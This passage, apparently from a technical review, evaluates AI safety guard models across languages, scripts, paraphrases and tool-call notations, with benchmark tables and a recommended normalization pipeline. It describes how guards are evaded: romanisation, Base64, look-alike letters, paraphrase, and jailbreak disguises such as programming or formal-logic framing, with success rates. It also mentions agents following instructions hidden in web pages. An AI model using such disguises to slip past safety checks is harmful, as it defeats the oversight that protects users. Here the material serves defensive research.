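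Adding languages to a guard's training data can create a new shortcut. Suppose half of all training examples are harmful, but the developer added Swahili mainly as translated attacks, so four in five Swahili examples are harmful. A guard that fits this data starts from odds of 4 to 1 that a Swahili message is harmful. If the content of a Swahili cooking question favours harmless by 2 to 1, the combined odds are still 2 to 1 for harmful, and the guard flags it. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe Swahili examples, the odds of harm would be 1 to 2 and the question would pass.

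Astroware AI designed *HaloGuard 1.0*, released in July 2026, to avoid this. Its training data covers 46 languages, with a balance of safe and unsafe examples in each. The developers also pair each kind of harmful prompt with a harmless one that has the same topic and alarming vocabulary but a different purpose. They then vary how the prompts are presented, using encodings, split requests, role play, claims of authority and changes of formatting.

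HaloGuard's 0.8-billion-parameter model averages an F1 of 90.9 on seven prompt benchmarks. The 4-billion-parameter model reaches 92.0 and lowers the false-positive rate from 4.3% to 3.5%. Qwen3Guard's 8B model averages 90.0 on the same seven, with its better mode chosen for each benchmark. HaloGuard's developers used the training portions of public benchmarks as models of style, which gave them some help. They also attribute most of the remaining misses to wrong labels, a conclusion that favours their company's own product. The seven benchmarks are in English, so these averages do not show whether the balancing worked in the other 45 languages.

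### Messages that mix languages

Code-switching is mixing two or more languages in one message, as in "Kal ek ananas lana for the party" (Hindi and English for "bring a pineapple tomorrow for the party"). It is an ordinary way to write. *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* (Sheth, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that 43% of people are bilingual and another 13% trilingual.

Messages that mix languages cause problems if an operator identifies one language per message and sends the message to a guard for that language. If the identifier returns "English" for the example, the English list has no entry for "ananas". If it returns "Hindi", the Hindi list probably contains only the Devanagari spelling. Labelling each word separately helps, but some spellings occur in both languages. "Main" is an English adjective and also a common romanised spelling of the Hindi word for "I".

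Multilingual guards work fairly well on text that mixes languages. On a set of requests that switch languages, PolyGuard's F1 was 88.6, compared with 94.1 for the English originals. The F1 of MD Judge, a guard trained mainly on English, fell from 91.2 to 50.0. CREST's smaller model scored 93.2 in its developers' own test. Nearly all the requests in this set are harmful, so the scores are a poor measure of false positives. Kumar and colleagues also used a benchmark with both safe and unsafe texts, where PolyGuard scored 87.9 in English, 85.1 on mixed text and 83.0 on full translations. Mixed text may be easier for guards than a full translation because some English words remain.

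### Romanised writing

Romanised text is written in Latin letters, although its language normally uses another script. It is common for Indian languages. *The Invisible Gap* (2026), a study of how well models write romanised text, also mentions Arabizi (Arabic), Finglish (Persian) and romanised Greek. Sheth and colleagues note that code-switching often comes with changes of script and irregular spelling, so all three can occur in one message.

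A word list in the native script matches nothing in romanised text, as Sabadin and colleagues found with Hindi. Adding Latin spellings helps only partly because none is standard. The Hindi word for pineapple, "अनानास", has two long vowels, and a writer can spell each as "a" or "aa", which gives four versions, from "ananas" to "anaanaas". Each further choice of this kind doubles the number, so a word with five has 32 versions.

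Software that transliterates by sound suits romanised text, although it fails on look-alike letters. Romanised Hindi is still ambiguous, because Latin letters distinguish fewer of its sounds than Devanagari does. For example, "d" stands for two different consonants, so "dal" can be "दाल" (lentils) or "डाल" (branch). A converter needs the surrounding words to choose between them, and *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) reports more wrong characters on messages of under five words.

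*BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) has the best measurements of guards on romanised text. The team took 2,049 Bangla prompts, 1,351 of them unsafe, and used software to make two more versions of each, one romanised and one mixed with English, Hindi or Urdu words. The table gives the guards' miss rates.

| Guard | Bangla script | Mixed | Romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% |
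| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% |
| IndicGuard (ten Indian languages) | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% |
| Six LLM judges, average | 47.0% | 49.1% | 63.4% |
| BanglaShield | 0.7% | 1.0% | 0.4% |

Each row reports rates for the same prompts, so the differences come from the written form. Romanisation roughly doubled the miss rates of PolyGuard and IndicGuard, while mixing barely changed them. The mixed prompts were still mostly in Bangla, and the software did not follow the grammar of natural code-switching. Real romanised text could be harder than this test, because people spell less consistently than software.

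The LLM judges' results vary widely around their average. Gemma 4 31B missed 47.4% of unsafe prompts in Bangla script and 49.1% in romanised form, while Command A+ missed 49.2% in Bangla script and 87.8% in romanised form.

The team also trained its own small classifier on one written form at a time. The results are F1 scores averaged over four labels, from safe to severe.

| Trained on | Tested on Bangla script | Tested on mixed | Tested on romanised |
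|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla script | 87.2 | 76.3 | 39.4 |
| Mixed | 81.2 | 85.9 | 42.9 |
| Romanised | 44.7 | 34.6 | 80.2 |
| All three | 87.8 | 88.3 | 84.4 |

Safety training in one script hardly carried over to the other, even though the base model's pretraining had included matched pairs of native and romanised text. This is a clear limit on what a shared representation provides. In CREST, by contrast, training on Hindi carried over to Assamese almost completely. A developer who wants a guard to work on romanised Bangla apparently has to train it on romanised Bangla.

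BanglaShield's own miss rates, 1% or less in testing, would probably be higher in use. Of the 698 safe test prompts, 576 are product complaints that the team turned into customer-service requests using fixed templates, and the training data contains many more like them. A classifier could do well on this test by recognising the templates and treating most other prompts as unsafe.

A missed prompt also does no harm if the model cannot interpret it. With PolyGuard in front of the six models, 19.6% of harmful requests in Bangla script got a harmful answer, compared with 22.5% in romanised form, a small rise considering how many more romanised prompts the guard missed. Command A+ complied with fewer harmful requests when they were romanised, probably because it could not interpret the text. The share of merely offensive prompts that it responded to appropriately also fell, from 71% to 25%.

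### Claimed coverage and text by native speakers

When developers say that a guard supports a language, they may mean that the base model was trained on text in that language, that the safety data includes it, or that someone has tested the guard on it.

| Guard | Languages claimed | Safety training | Tests outside English |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 17 | 17 languages, mostly machine-translated | Mostly translations, with posts by real users in a few languages |
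| Qwen3Guard | 119 | 95% of the data from 13 languages | 40 languages in the largest test, ten with separate scores |
| CREST | 100 | 13 languages, 12 of them machine-translated | Mostly machine translations |

Machine-translated tests are a poor substitute for what native speakers write. Their language resembles that of machine-translated training data, and their topics come from the English original. CREST's larger model beat the smaller one on average in all 11 low-resource languages when the tests were translations. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a naturally collected set of prompts about culturally specific harms, the larger model scored 56.8 and the smaller one 69.4. An operator relying on the translated tests would have chosen the worse model for these prompts. An English-only guard scored 67.4 on the same set, so the difficulty may lie more in the local content than in the language.

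Kabir and colleagues give similar evidence for Bangla. Native speakers wrote some of their prompts from Bangladeshi court records and news reports. The LLM judges gave only 9.0% of these prompts the correct label out of four, but that figure exaggerates the problem because about four in five belong to the "severe" category, which the judges rarely chose for prompts from any source. The models' responses allow a fairer comparison. They were appropriate for 53.9% of the native speakers' prompts, compared with 79.6% of severe prompts from all sources.

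Local training data seems to help. According to the review, CultureGuard, a guard trained on data adapted to local cultures in nine languages, did better outside English than guards trained on plain translations. LionGuard 2 is a guard for Singapore, and its developers found that simple translations in the training data made it worse. Before relying on a claim that a guard supports Bangla, an operator should therefore ask for its miss and false-positive rates on messages that Bangla speakers wrote, with separate figures for Bangla script and Latin letters.

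## Paraphrase and harm without marked words

A guard can cover every language and script its users write in and still miss a message that avoids the expected words. Suppose the operator banned "pineapple" because it is the answer to a quiz. When a player asks for help, the model replies that the answer is the spiky tropical fruit with a tuft of leaves on top. The reply reveals the answer in ordinary English without the banned word, so normalizing, decoding or translating it would not help the guard catch it.

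### Why a meaning has no standard form

Normalization, skeletons and decoders all reduce variants of a text to one form. The guard applies the same function *c* to the message and to its word list, then looks for a match. To handle paraphrase this way, it would need a function that gives two texts the same result exactly when they have the same meaning.

Phrases can be more or less similar in meaning. "Pineapple", "spiky tropical fruit", "tropical fruit" and "fruit" form a chain in which each step changes the meaning only a little. If *c* gave each neighbouring pair the same form, "pineapple" and "fruit" would also share a form, and the guard would flag every mention of fruit. If *c* gave any neighbouring pair different forms, the guard would treat two very similar phrases differently. Chains of look-alikes cause the same problem for skeletons, but the only result is some odd pairs. What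 a phrase reveals also depends on the reader. A player who has narrowed the answer down to a pineapple or a carrot can work it out from the word "fruit" alone.

Even without a standard form, a developer can train a guard to give similar scores to different rewordings of a text. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) first measured how consistently six guard models scored such rewordings. A small language model answered a set of prompts, reworded its answers, and discarded any rewording it judged to have changed the meaning. The guards then scored each version from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe).

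At least one rewording changed the verdict for fewer than 1% of original answers that scored 0.75 or more, and for 36% to 75% of those that scored 0.25 or less, depending on the guard. Rewording can evidently turn many "unsafe" verdicts into "safe" ones, but some of the originals may have been safe all along. In the paper's example, a guard gives 0.98 to "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" and 0.41 to an equally harmless refusal that contains the word "unsafe". Round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75% also suggest that few original answers scored as unsafe.

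Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to bring the scores *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ of a set of rewordings closer to a common target *t*, by minimising

(1/*n*) · ( |*p*₁ − *t*| + … + |*p*ₙ − *t*| ).

If four rewordings score 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.95, their mean is 0.50, so training towards the mean would raise the three low scores because of one outlier. When a few scores were unusually high, the team used a lower target, such as the 25th percentile (about 0.34 here). This training cut the average rate of changed verdicts by 45% to 81%, with little or no loss of accuracy on a separate benchmark.

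The improvement only partly carried over to unfamiliar styles such as legalese and pirate talk. For the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3 and Granite Guardian, verdicts became more stable on low-scoring answers but less stable on confidently safe ones. Granite Guardian's rate of changed verdicts on those safe answers rose from 18.9% to 26.9%.

### One cause for two kinds of error

In the quiz, a word list also makes the opposite mistake by blocking "Is there pineapple on this pizza?", which doesn't reveal the answer. Both errors occur because the list checks for a word, while the operator cares whether a message reveals the answer. Adding "spiky" and "tropical" to the list would catch the paraphrase, but it would also block harmless messages about cacti and holidays.

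Sabadin and colleagues argue that moderation systems in general fail in this way, because they judge a message's form (how it looks) instead of its function (what it does). The systems therefore flag harmless speech that resembles abuse and miss harm that doesn't. Researchers usually treat the two errors separately, as a fairness problem and a coverage problem. Most of the evidence for them also comes from different groups of people. The best-documented over-flagging affects African American English, while the evidence of missed harm mainly concerns languages with little training data. The idea that both errors have the same cause was therefore an inference that needed testing.

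Sabadin and Harding co-founded Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour in conversations, and Kingston advises it, so the authors have an interest in the answer. They tested none of Tuteliq's products and used public test cases and openly licensed models.

Contrastive pairs, which share wording but differ in function, are a natural way to test the claim. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) takes this approach in 3,728 short English test cases. Eighteen of its 29 tests contain hateful statements, and the other 11 contain harmless ones that look similar. For instance, a statement of loathing for a group of people is paired with "I really can't stand cauliflower". Other pairs contrast a slur used as an insult with the same slur used by members of the group it targets about themselves.

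The four systems tested in 2020 classified only 18% to 40% of these reclaimed slurs correctly, but at least 98% of harmless swearing. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that the training data contained plenty of harmless swearing but few reclaimed slurs. If so, a learned system can tell how a word is being used when it has been trained on enough examples of each use.

HateCheck also includes counter-speech, which repeats a hateful statement to condemn it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) relates this to the philosophical distinction between using a word and mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", whereas "'Bananas' has 7 letters" only mentions it. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the counter-speech where it had mistaken a mention for a use, compared with 4.5% of the rest. Prompts that explained the distinction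 reduced these errors.

### Five systems in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues tested five systems on HateCheck and its successor, *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022). For the successor, native speakers adapted the English cases to ten more languages, with the Hindi written in Latin letters. From each language, Sabadin and colleagues took about 900 harmless cases that resemble hate speech and about 140 hateful statements that contain no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. The guard models judged all the hateful statements but, in nine of the languages, only about 420 of the harmless cases.

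The table gives the share of harmless cases flagged and the share of hateful statements missed.

| System | English: flagged / missed | Arabic: flagged / missed | Romanised Hindi: flagged / missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7% / 60.7% | 4.3% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% / 42.1% | 43.9% / 51.7% | 57.7% / 18.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 41.3% / 15.0% | 43.4% / 49.7% | 22.7% / 72.1% |
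| Qwen3Guard 8B | 26.2% / 8.6% | 28.7% / 63.4% | 19.9% / 77.1% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 60.7% / 0.7% | 69.0% / 15.9% | 56.7% / 40.0% |

The word list's results closely fit the claim that both errors have a common cause. Across the eleven languages, the list missed less hate where it flagged more harmless text (rank correlation of −0.91). Its coverage of a language determined which error was more common. Adding very common words to the English list cut misses to 45.7% but raised false flags to 70.2%.

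Error rates depend on where the operator sets the threshold, so Sabadin and colleagues also compared AUC, the chance of ranking a hateful statement above a harmless one. The word list gives only yes or no, and so did the native speakers who had labelled the test cases. If such a judge catches a share *h* of the hateful statements and passes a share *s* of the harmless ones, counting ties as half gives

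AUC = *hs* + ½[ *h*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *h*)*s* ] = (*h* + *s*)/2.

This average is called balanced accuracy. For the English word list it is (39.3% + 47.3%)/2, or about 0.43, which is worse than guessing.

| Language | Native speakers | PolyGuard | Qwen3Guard 8B | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Classifier | Word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Mandarin | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
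| Spanish | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Italian | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Dutch | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| German | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Portuguese | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| French | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Polish | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Arabic | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
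| Hindi (romanised) | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

The guard models scored between 0.54 and 0.87, and the native speakers between 0.70 and 0.99. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was reliably worse than the native speakers. Three of the four exceptions are the guard models in French, where the native speakers labelled 55% of the harmless cases as hateful. The English standard is unusually high because the suite kept only cases on which its labellers agreed, but excluding English hardly changes the result (46 of 50).

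The larger guard models did much better than the small one in nine languages, averaging 0.81 against its 0.65. They barely improved on it in Arabic and romanised Hindi, so the gap between languages grew.

These scores show that the guards separate the two groups of statements poorly, but not that they do so because they judge form. All three guards were used outside their intended task, which is to judge requests to a language model under a broad safety policy. A guard applying such a policy might reasonably flag a message that quotes hate speech, whatever the purpose. In Arabic and romanised Hindi, a simpler explanation is that the guards interpret the text poorly, which would also fit PolyGuard's trouble with romanised Bangla.

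General-purpose models do much better when the prompt asks specifically about hate speech. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four of them on all the English cases and found balanced accuracies from 0.953 to 0.966. This set is easier because it includes hate with slurs and explicit insults, and the models may have seen it in training. Still, accuracy on quotations in counter-speech has risen sharply since 2020, when Google's Perspective classifier got 27 of the 173 right. MiniMax M3.1 Flash got 146 right.

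Some of their remaining errors have causes other than alarming vocabulary. Wang and Song compared sentences that were identical except for the group they named. The model Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. It made this mistake in 30 sentence patterns. In 22 of them, it explained the statement about women as personal dislike or denied that it targeted a group, but recognised an attack on a group when the sentence named a different one. Giving the model a definition of hate speech that explicitly covered sex did not reliably close the gap.

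A single cause therefore explains the word list's errors well but the guard models' errors only in part, because poor comprehension and inconsistent definitions can produce the same two errors. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) also found both errors in South-East Asian languages outside these eleven, with models struggling on both implicit hate and counter-speech.

### Gaps between languages that arise by chance

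Sabadin and colleagues want developers to report the gap between the best- and worst-served languages as a headline result, but they warn that chance alone produces one. Suppose a guard's true error rate is *p* in every one of *K* languages, and each test has *n* independent cases. The measured rates will vary around *p*, and the expected difference between the highest and lowest is roughly

*d* · √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* ),

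where *d* is the expected range of *K* random draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten languages *d* is about 3.08. With a 10% error rate and 100 cases per language, the square root is 3 percentage points, so the expected gap is about 9.2 points even though the guard serves every language equally well. The simulations by Sabadin and colleagues give the same figure:

| Languages compared | 100 cases each | 400 cases each | 800 cases each |
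|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 points | 1.7 points | 1.2 points |
| 5 | 6.9 points | 3.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 9.2 points | 4.6 points | 3.3 points |
| 20 | 11.1 points | 5.6 points | 4.0 points |

Bootstrapping, a common way to estimate uncertainty by resampling the data many times and recalculating the result, works badly for the gap between the highest and lowest rates. That gap cannot be negative, so in simulations the 95% intervals never included a true gap of zero. When the true gap was 10 points, they included it only 64% to 76% of the time. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) had already shown that common measures of disparity between groups exaggerate it, and that resampling adds further noise that the usual correction does not account for.

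A better check is to shuffle the results among the languages many times and see how large a gap appears by chance. HateCheck generates many cases from each sentence pattern, so Sabadin and colleagues kept the cases from each pattern together when they shuffled.

| System and error | Measured gap | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Word list, harmless cases flagged | 52.7 points | 8.5 points |
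| Qwen3Guard 8B, hate missed | 68.6 points | 23.5 points |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, harmless cases flagged | 11.2 points | 11.6 points |
| PolyGuard, hate missed | 39.3 points | 12.7 points |
| PolyGuard, harmless cases flagged | 12.3 points | 12.6 points |

The guards' rates of missed hate therefore do differ between languages, but the differences in their rates of false flags may be due to chance. This weakens the finding by Sabadin and colleagues that Arabic is the language in which PolyGuard both flags the most harmless text and misses unusually many hateful statements. PolyGuard does miss unusually many in Arabic, but its 69.0% false-flag rate there is part of a spread across languages no larger than chance would produce.

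Larger tests would make it easier to detect differences in error rates between languages. At a 10% error rate, about 200 independent cases per language give an 80% chance of detecting a language whose rate is 10 points higher. Detecting a 5-point difference with the same probability takes about 800 per language. The hateful statements in this comparison come from only about 20 sentence patterns per language, so adding more cases from the same patterns would barely improve detection.

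### One action, several notations

HateCheck keeps the wording similar and changes the function. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *TOOLROSETTA*, did the reverse with AI agents, which act by calling software tools. A guard can check each call before it runs. If an agent orders two pineapples, it could write the same call in any of these forms:

| Form | The call |
|---|---|
| JSON, a standard data format | `order_fruit {"item": "pineapple", "quantity": 2}` |
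| Python code | `order_fruit(item="pineapple", quantity=2)` |
| Shell command | `order_fruit --item pineapple --quantity 2` |
| Prose | I will now order a quantity of 2 of the item pineapple. |

Developers usually train and test these guards on JSON, although many coding agents write Python or shell commands. Demirkiran and Ernstberger of Kontext rewrote 1,938 tool calls from the AgentDojo and AgentHarm benchmarks in Python and shell. They converted each version back to confirm that the tool and its inputs were unchanged. As a control, they made trivial changes, such as adding a space, to see how often these alone changed a guard's verdict.

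The next table covers some of the eleven guards on AgentDojo. The last two columns show what happened when the calls became shell commands.

| Guard | False-positive rate on JSON | Change in false-positive rate | Change in share of harmful calls caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (LLM judge) | 1% | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (LLM judge) | 8% | +2.5 | +0.3 |
| StepGuard | 4% | +0.3 | 0.0 |
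| TS-Guard | 8% | +21.2 | +6.6 |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | +26.8 | +6.2 |
| AgentDoG | 63% | +29.8 | 0.0 |
| Safiron | 16% | +47.1 | +34.9 |

The frontier LLM judges hardly changed, but four of the five specialised guards blocked many more harmless calls. They did not miss harmful calls more often, so the shell form disrupted ordinary work without making these guards easier to evade. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, found similar differences among eight judges of chatbot answers. Most were barely affected when only the tone around an answer changed, while a few were much more sensitive.

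The count of four in five overstates the evidence against specialised guards. ShieldAgent, AgentDoG and Safiron normally judge whole plans or sequences of actions, and they performed poorly even on the original calls. Of the two guards designed for single steps, only TS-Guard changed. StepGuard was trained on pairs with the same context and different actions, which may have taught it to attend to the action, but five guards are too few to tell.

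A parser of about forty lines restored these Python and shell versions exactly to the standard form of a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and its inputs. The guard then gave its usual verdict. The parser would not handle arbitrary programs written by an agent.

No parser can recover the exact call from prose, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, given the list of tools, did so for 1,745 of about 1,920 sentences. Nearly all its errors were minor, such as including a full stop in a value. The task was easier than ordinary paraphrase because every sentence had to contain the inputs word for word, which ruled out descriptions such as "two of those spiky fruits". In the seven guards that accept free text, prose changed verdicts less than the other forms did.

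### What a single message cannot show

One objection to judging messages by their function is that a message on its own often doesn't determine its function. If a player in the quiz asks "Is it a pineapple?" and the model answers "Yes", it gives the answer away, but the same reply is harmless after almost any other question.

Sabadin and colleagues themselves raise a more serious case, in which a stranger asks a child to keep their chats secret from a parent, and an older sibling sends the same words about a surprise present. A guard that receives only the message must classify both the same way, so it gets one of them wrong. On a test of only such pairs, its miss rate and false-positive rate would add up to 100%, however capable it was. They know of no public test set of such pairs for grooming, coercion or scams, so their comparison does not show whether a system designed to recognise behaviour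 would do better.

The objection does not account for the guards' poor results on HateCheck. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues left out cases that depend on a conversation or social setting, and native speakers who saw only the English sentences reached a balanced accuracy of 0.99. Readers can identify much of a message's function from its text alone, at least in cases written to be clear.

For agents, the missing context includes what the user has authorised. An order for 500 pineapples is fine if a caterer asked for it and harmful if the instruction came from a web page the agent read. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that no function of the model's output can decide such cases. It also holds that the harm in ordinary text, unlike the harm in actions, depends on the text alone, but the secrecy example is a good reason to doubt that.

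Giving the guard more context helps only if the context contains the relevant facts. In one of Demirkiran and Ernstberger's experiments, Gemini acted as the guard without seeing the user's request, and removing the agent's stated reason for its action lowered the share of harmful AgentHarm calls it caught by 4.4 percentage points. When Gemini could see the request, removing the reason caused no such loss. The agent's reason had substituted for the missing request, which is risky if the agent is mistaken or has followed a malicious instruction.

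Developers can also label separate judgements separately. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) has annotators label sensitive wording, the author's intent and practical guidance independently. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) labels harmful intent and harmful content separately across a whole conversation. In the quiz, a player who asks for the answer and gets a refusal shows harmful intent, but the conversation contains no harmful content. The reverse happens when the model gives the answer to someone who asked about pizza. The operator might ignore the first case and block the second.

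Conversation-level labels would be enough to classify the "Yes" in the quiz, because the transcript includes the question. They would be enough for the secrecy example only if earlier messages revealed who the sender was. Otherwise the guard would need information from outside the conversation, such as the users' ages and relationship, and reading more of people's private messages to find it would reduce their privacy.

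## Combining the checks, and what they cost ordinary users

An operator who wants to catch "pineapple" when it is written in look-alike letters, encoded in Base64, translated into Swahili or paraphrased needs several checks. Their order matters because some destroy information that others need. Each check also makes mistakes, and when harmful messages are rare, most of those mistakes affect people who have done nothing wrong.

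### Seven steps in order

1. Keep the message exactly as it arrived.
2. Make a cleaned copy for judging, with characters normalized, look-alikes mapped and capitals folded.
3. Compare the copy with the original and record what changed.
4. Decode passages in known encodings, up to a fixed limit, and clean the results as in step 2.
5. Identify the language of each passage.
6. Classify the meaning.
7. Check the model's answer.

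The software saves the original message first because the cleaning can't be reversed. If it overwrote the message, step 3 would have nothing to compare and the model would receive damaged text.

The order within step 2 also matters. translit includes a recipe for guards that applies NFKC, strips accents, maps look-alikes, and then folds case. If a sender writes "PIΝEAPPLE" with a Greek capital nu in place of the "N", this recipe maps the nu to "N" and then folds the word to the banned "pineapple". If the guard folds case first, the nu becomes a small "ν", which Unicode's table maps to "v", and the guard misses the resulting "piveapple".

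The comparison comes before decoding because a decoded passage differs from the original in nearly every character, which would hide a single swapped letter.

The decoder needs a lightly cleaned copy, with full-width letters converted and invisible characters deleted but the capitals intact, because Base64 is case-sensitive. In the fully cleaned copy, case folding turns "cGluZWFwcGxl" into "cgluzwfwcgxl", which decodes to nine bytes that are not valid text, so the guard would discard them. The decoded text then goes back through step 2, since it may contain look-alikes.

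Language identification follows decoding because a Swahili request in Base64 looks like random Latin letters. It should also use the lightly cleaned copy, because translit's recipe for guards turns "Москва" (Moscow) into "mocĸвa", which is not a word in any language. Once the guard has identified the language, it can repeat step 2 with the right settings, such as Turkish case folding or Cyrillic as the target for look-alikes.

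The classifier comes last among the input checks because it usually needs the most computing power and works better on text that earlier steps have repaired. An operator could save time by blocking as soon as the word list finds a match, but this would also block harmless questions such as "Is there pineapple on this pizza?" A better approach is to run the classifier when the word list finds a match.

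### When the cleaned copy replaces the prompt

An operator could simplify the pipeline by sending the cleaned copy to the model. The table shows how this would change some ordinary text.

| Original | Cleaning step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| نامه‌ای (Persian, "a letter") | Delete invisible characters | نامهای ("names") |
| ශ්‍රී ලංකා (Sinhala, "Sri Lanka") | Delete invisible characters | ශ්රී ලංකා (the first word has the wrong shape) |
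| 👩‍🔬 (a woman scientist) | Delete invisible characters | 👩🔬 (a woman and a microscope) |
| 2¼ cups | NFKC | 21⁄4 cups |
| ℝ (the real numbers) | NFKC | R |
| gpt-4o | Turn digits into similar letters | gpt-ao |
| Москва | Map look-alikes to Latin | mocĸвa |
| Привет мир (Russian, "hello world") | Delete everything outside ASCII | a single space |

The first two rows come from the Unicode Consortium's standard on identifiers. Persian uses an invisible character called a zero-width non-joiner to stop two letters from connecting, and Sinhala uses a zero-width joiner to combine letters into one shape. The standard also gives a Malayalam word for "eyewitness" that is misspelled without its non-joiner. Many emoji are sequences of characters linked by joiners, and some also need variation selectors or invisible tag characters.

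Banning joiners can also block ordinary names. rathne, a user of the Sinhala Wikipedia, reported that people could not register names such as "සසීන්ද්‍ර" because the software banned the joiner in usernames. Someone replied suggesting that the software allow it between Sinhala characters. The Consortium's standard similarly permits joiners only in contexts where a script needs them.

The numerical changes are more dangerous because the result still looks plausible. A model that receives "21⁄4 cups" may calculate with five and a quarter cups instead of two and a quarter. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text", partly because they erase distinctions used in mathematical notation. It recommends NFC for general text, so an operator who has to normalize the prompt itself should use NFC.

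translit does not turn digits into letters at all, because this would corrupt model names, versions and quantities. It therefore leaves "p1neapple" unchanged. A guard can still convert digits in an extra copy that it uses only for matching, where an error can cause a false match but cannot change what the model receives.

### Training on raw text and judging cleaned text

If a guard includes a trained classifier, the developer also has to decide whether to normalize its training data. Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DeBERTa-ConPara* with a detector of AI-written text. Their data included RAID, a benchmark with many altered versions of the same articles. They trained the detector on raw or normalized text, then tested each version on both. The table shows the share of AI-written texts each version caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

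| Training text | Text judged | AI-written texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized | Normalized | 94.5% |
| Normalized | Raw | 79.5% |
| Raw | Raw | 93.8% |
| Raw | Normalized | 96.6% |

Normalizing the training data removed useful examples. Texts with look-alike or invisible characters became identical to their originals, and the software then deleted the duplicates. This reduced a sample of 1,892 RAID texts to 1,223, a loss of 35.4%.

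Normalizing text when the detector judged it helped regardless of how the team had trained the detector. Nearly all the benefit came from two of the twelve kinds of alteration, look-alike characters and zero-width spaces. On two other English collections with no altered characters, normalization made almost no difference.

The advantage of training on raw text is less certain once the guard normalizes its input before classifying it. That advantage was only 2.1 points in the table, while three training runs of one configuration, differing only in their random starting point, varied by 10.7 points. The better argument for raw training is that a table of look-alikes will always have gaps. Without normalization before classification, the detector trained on raw text caught 85.8% of texts with look-alikes and 73.8% of those with zero-width spaces, while the one trained on normalized text caught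 11.1% and 1.1%. A guard trained on raw text may therefore still catch alterations that normalization misses, at least if they resemble those in its training data.

These results cover only English, and the detector identifies machine-written text rather than harmful text. Wholesale normalization could do more damage in Persian or Sinhala, where it removes part of the spelling.

### Checking the answer as well as the question

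The last check, on the model's output, covers harm that is not visible in the prompt. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the examples of a conversation that escalates slowly and a web page that contains hidden instructions to the model. The output check has to run after the model has started writing, because before then it would only repeat the input check.

An output guard can make the same mistake even when it is given the answer. Lenin and colleagues trained one on 478,532 answers, of which 144,721 were unsafe. All but 3,122 of the unsafe answers were harmful from the first word, and on such data a guard can do well by judging the prompt alone. To test for this, the team gave the guard pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. It got only 13.9% of the pairs right.

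In the pineapple quiz, such a guard would block the model's refusal to reveal the answer because the player had asked for it. It would also tend to repeat the input guard's errors, so the operator would be running a second check for little added protection.

To correct this, the team added 106,043 answers designed around the guard's mistakes. About half of the unsafe answers became harmful only partway through. The team then averaged the weights of the original and retrained models. On six English benchmarks, average F1 rose from 72.8 to 83.6 and false positives fell by 38%.

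The guard scores each token as the model writes, and stops the answer at the first token *t* where

*p*ₜ ≥ 0.975, or both *p*ₜ₋₁ ≥ 0.70 and *p*ₜ ≥ 0.70.

If the scores are 0.40, 0.80, 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, the guard ignores the isolated 0.80 and stops at the fifth token. The higher threshold lets it stop on a single token. A rule that required a long run of high scores would miss a one-word answer, such as "Yes" to "Is it a pineapple?"

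### Rewriting text instead of judging it

An operator can also rewrite text so that any disguise stops working, without first checking for one. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested a defence called SemanticSmooth on two open models, using harmful requests in two disguises. SemanticSmooth has the model answer several paraphrases of a prompt and chooses among the answers by majority vote.

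| Disguise | Harmful answers, no defence | Harmful answers, with paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| A programming task | 57% and 60% | 2% and 2% |
| Formal logic | 39% and 51% | 30% and 47% |

Paraphrasing works best against disguises that depend on exact wording. It probably breaks a program that the model would have to complete, but a request in formal logic can keep its meaning when reworded. If the model described a pineapple as a spiky tropical fruit, a good paraphrase would still reveal the answer.

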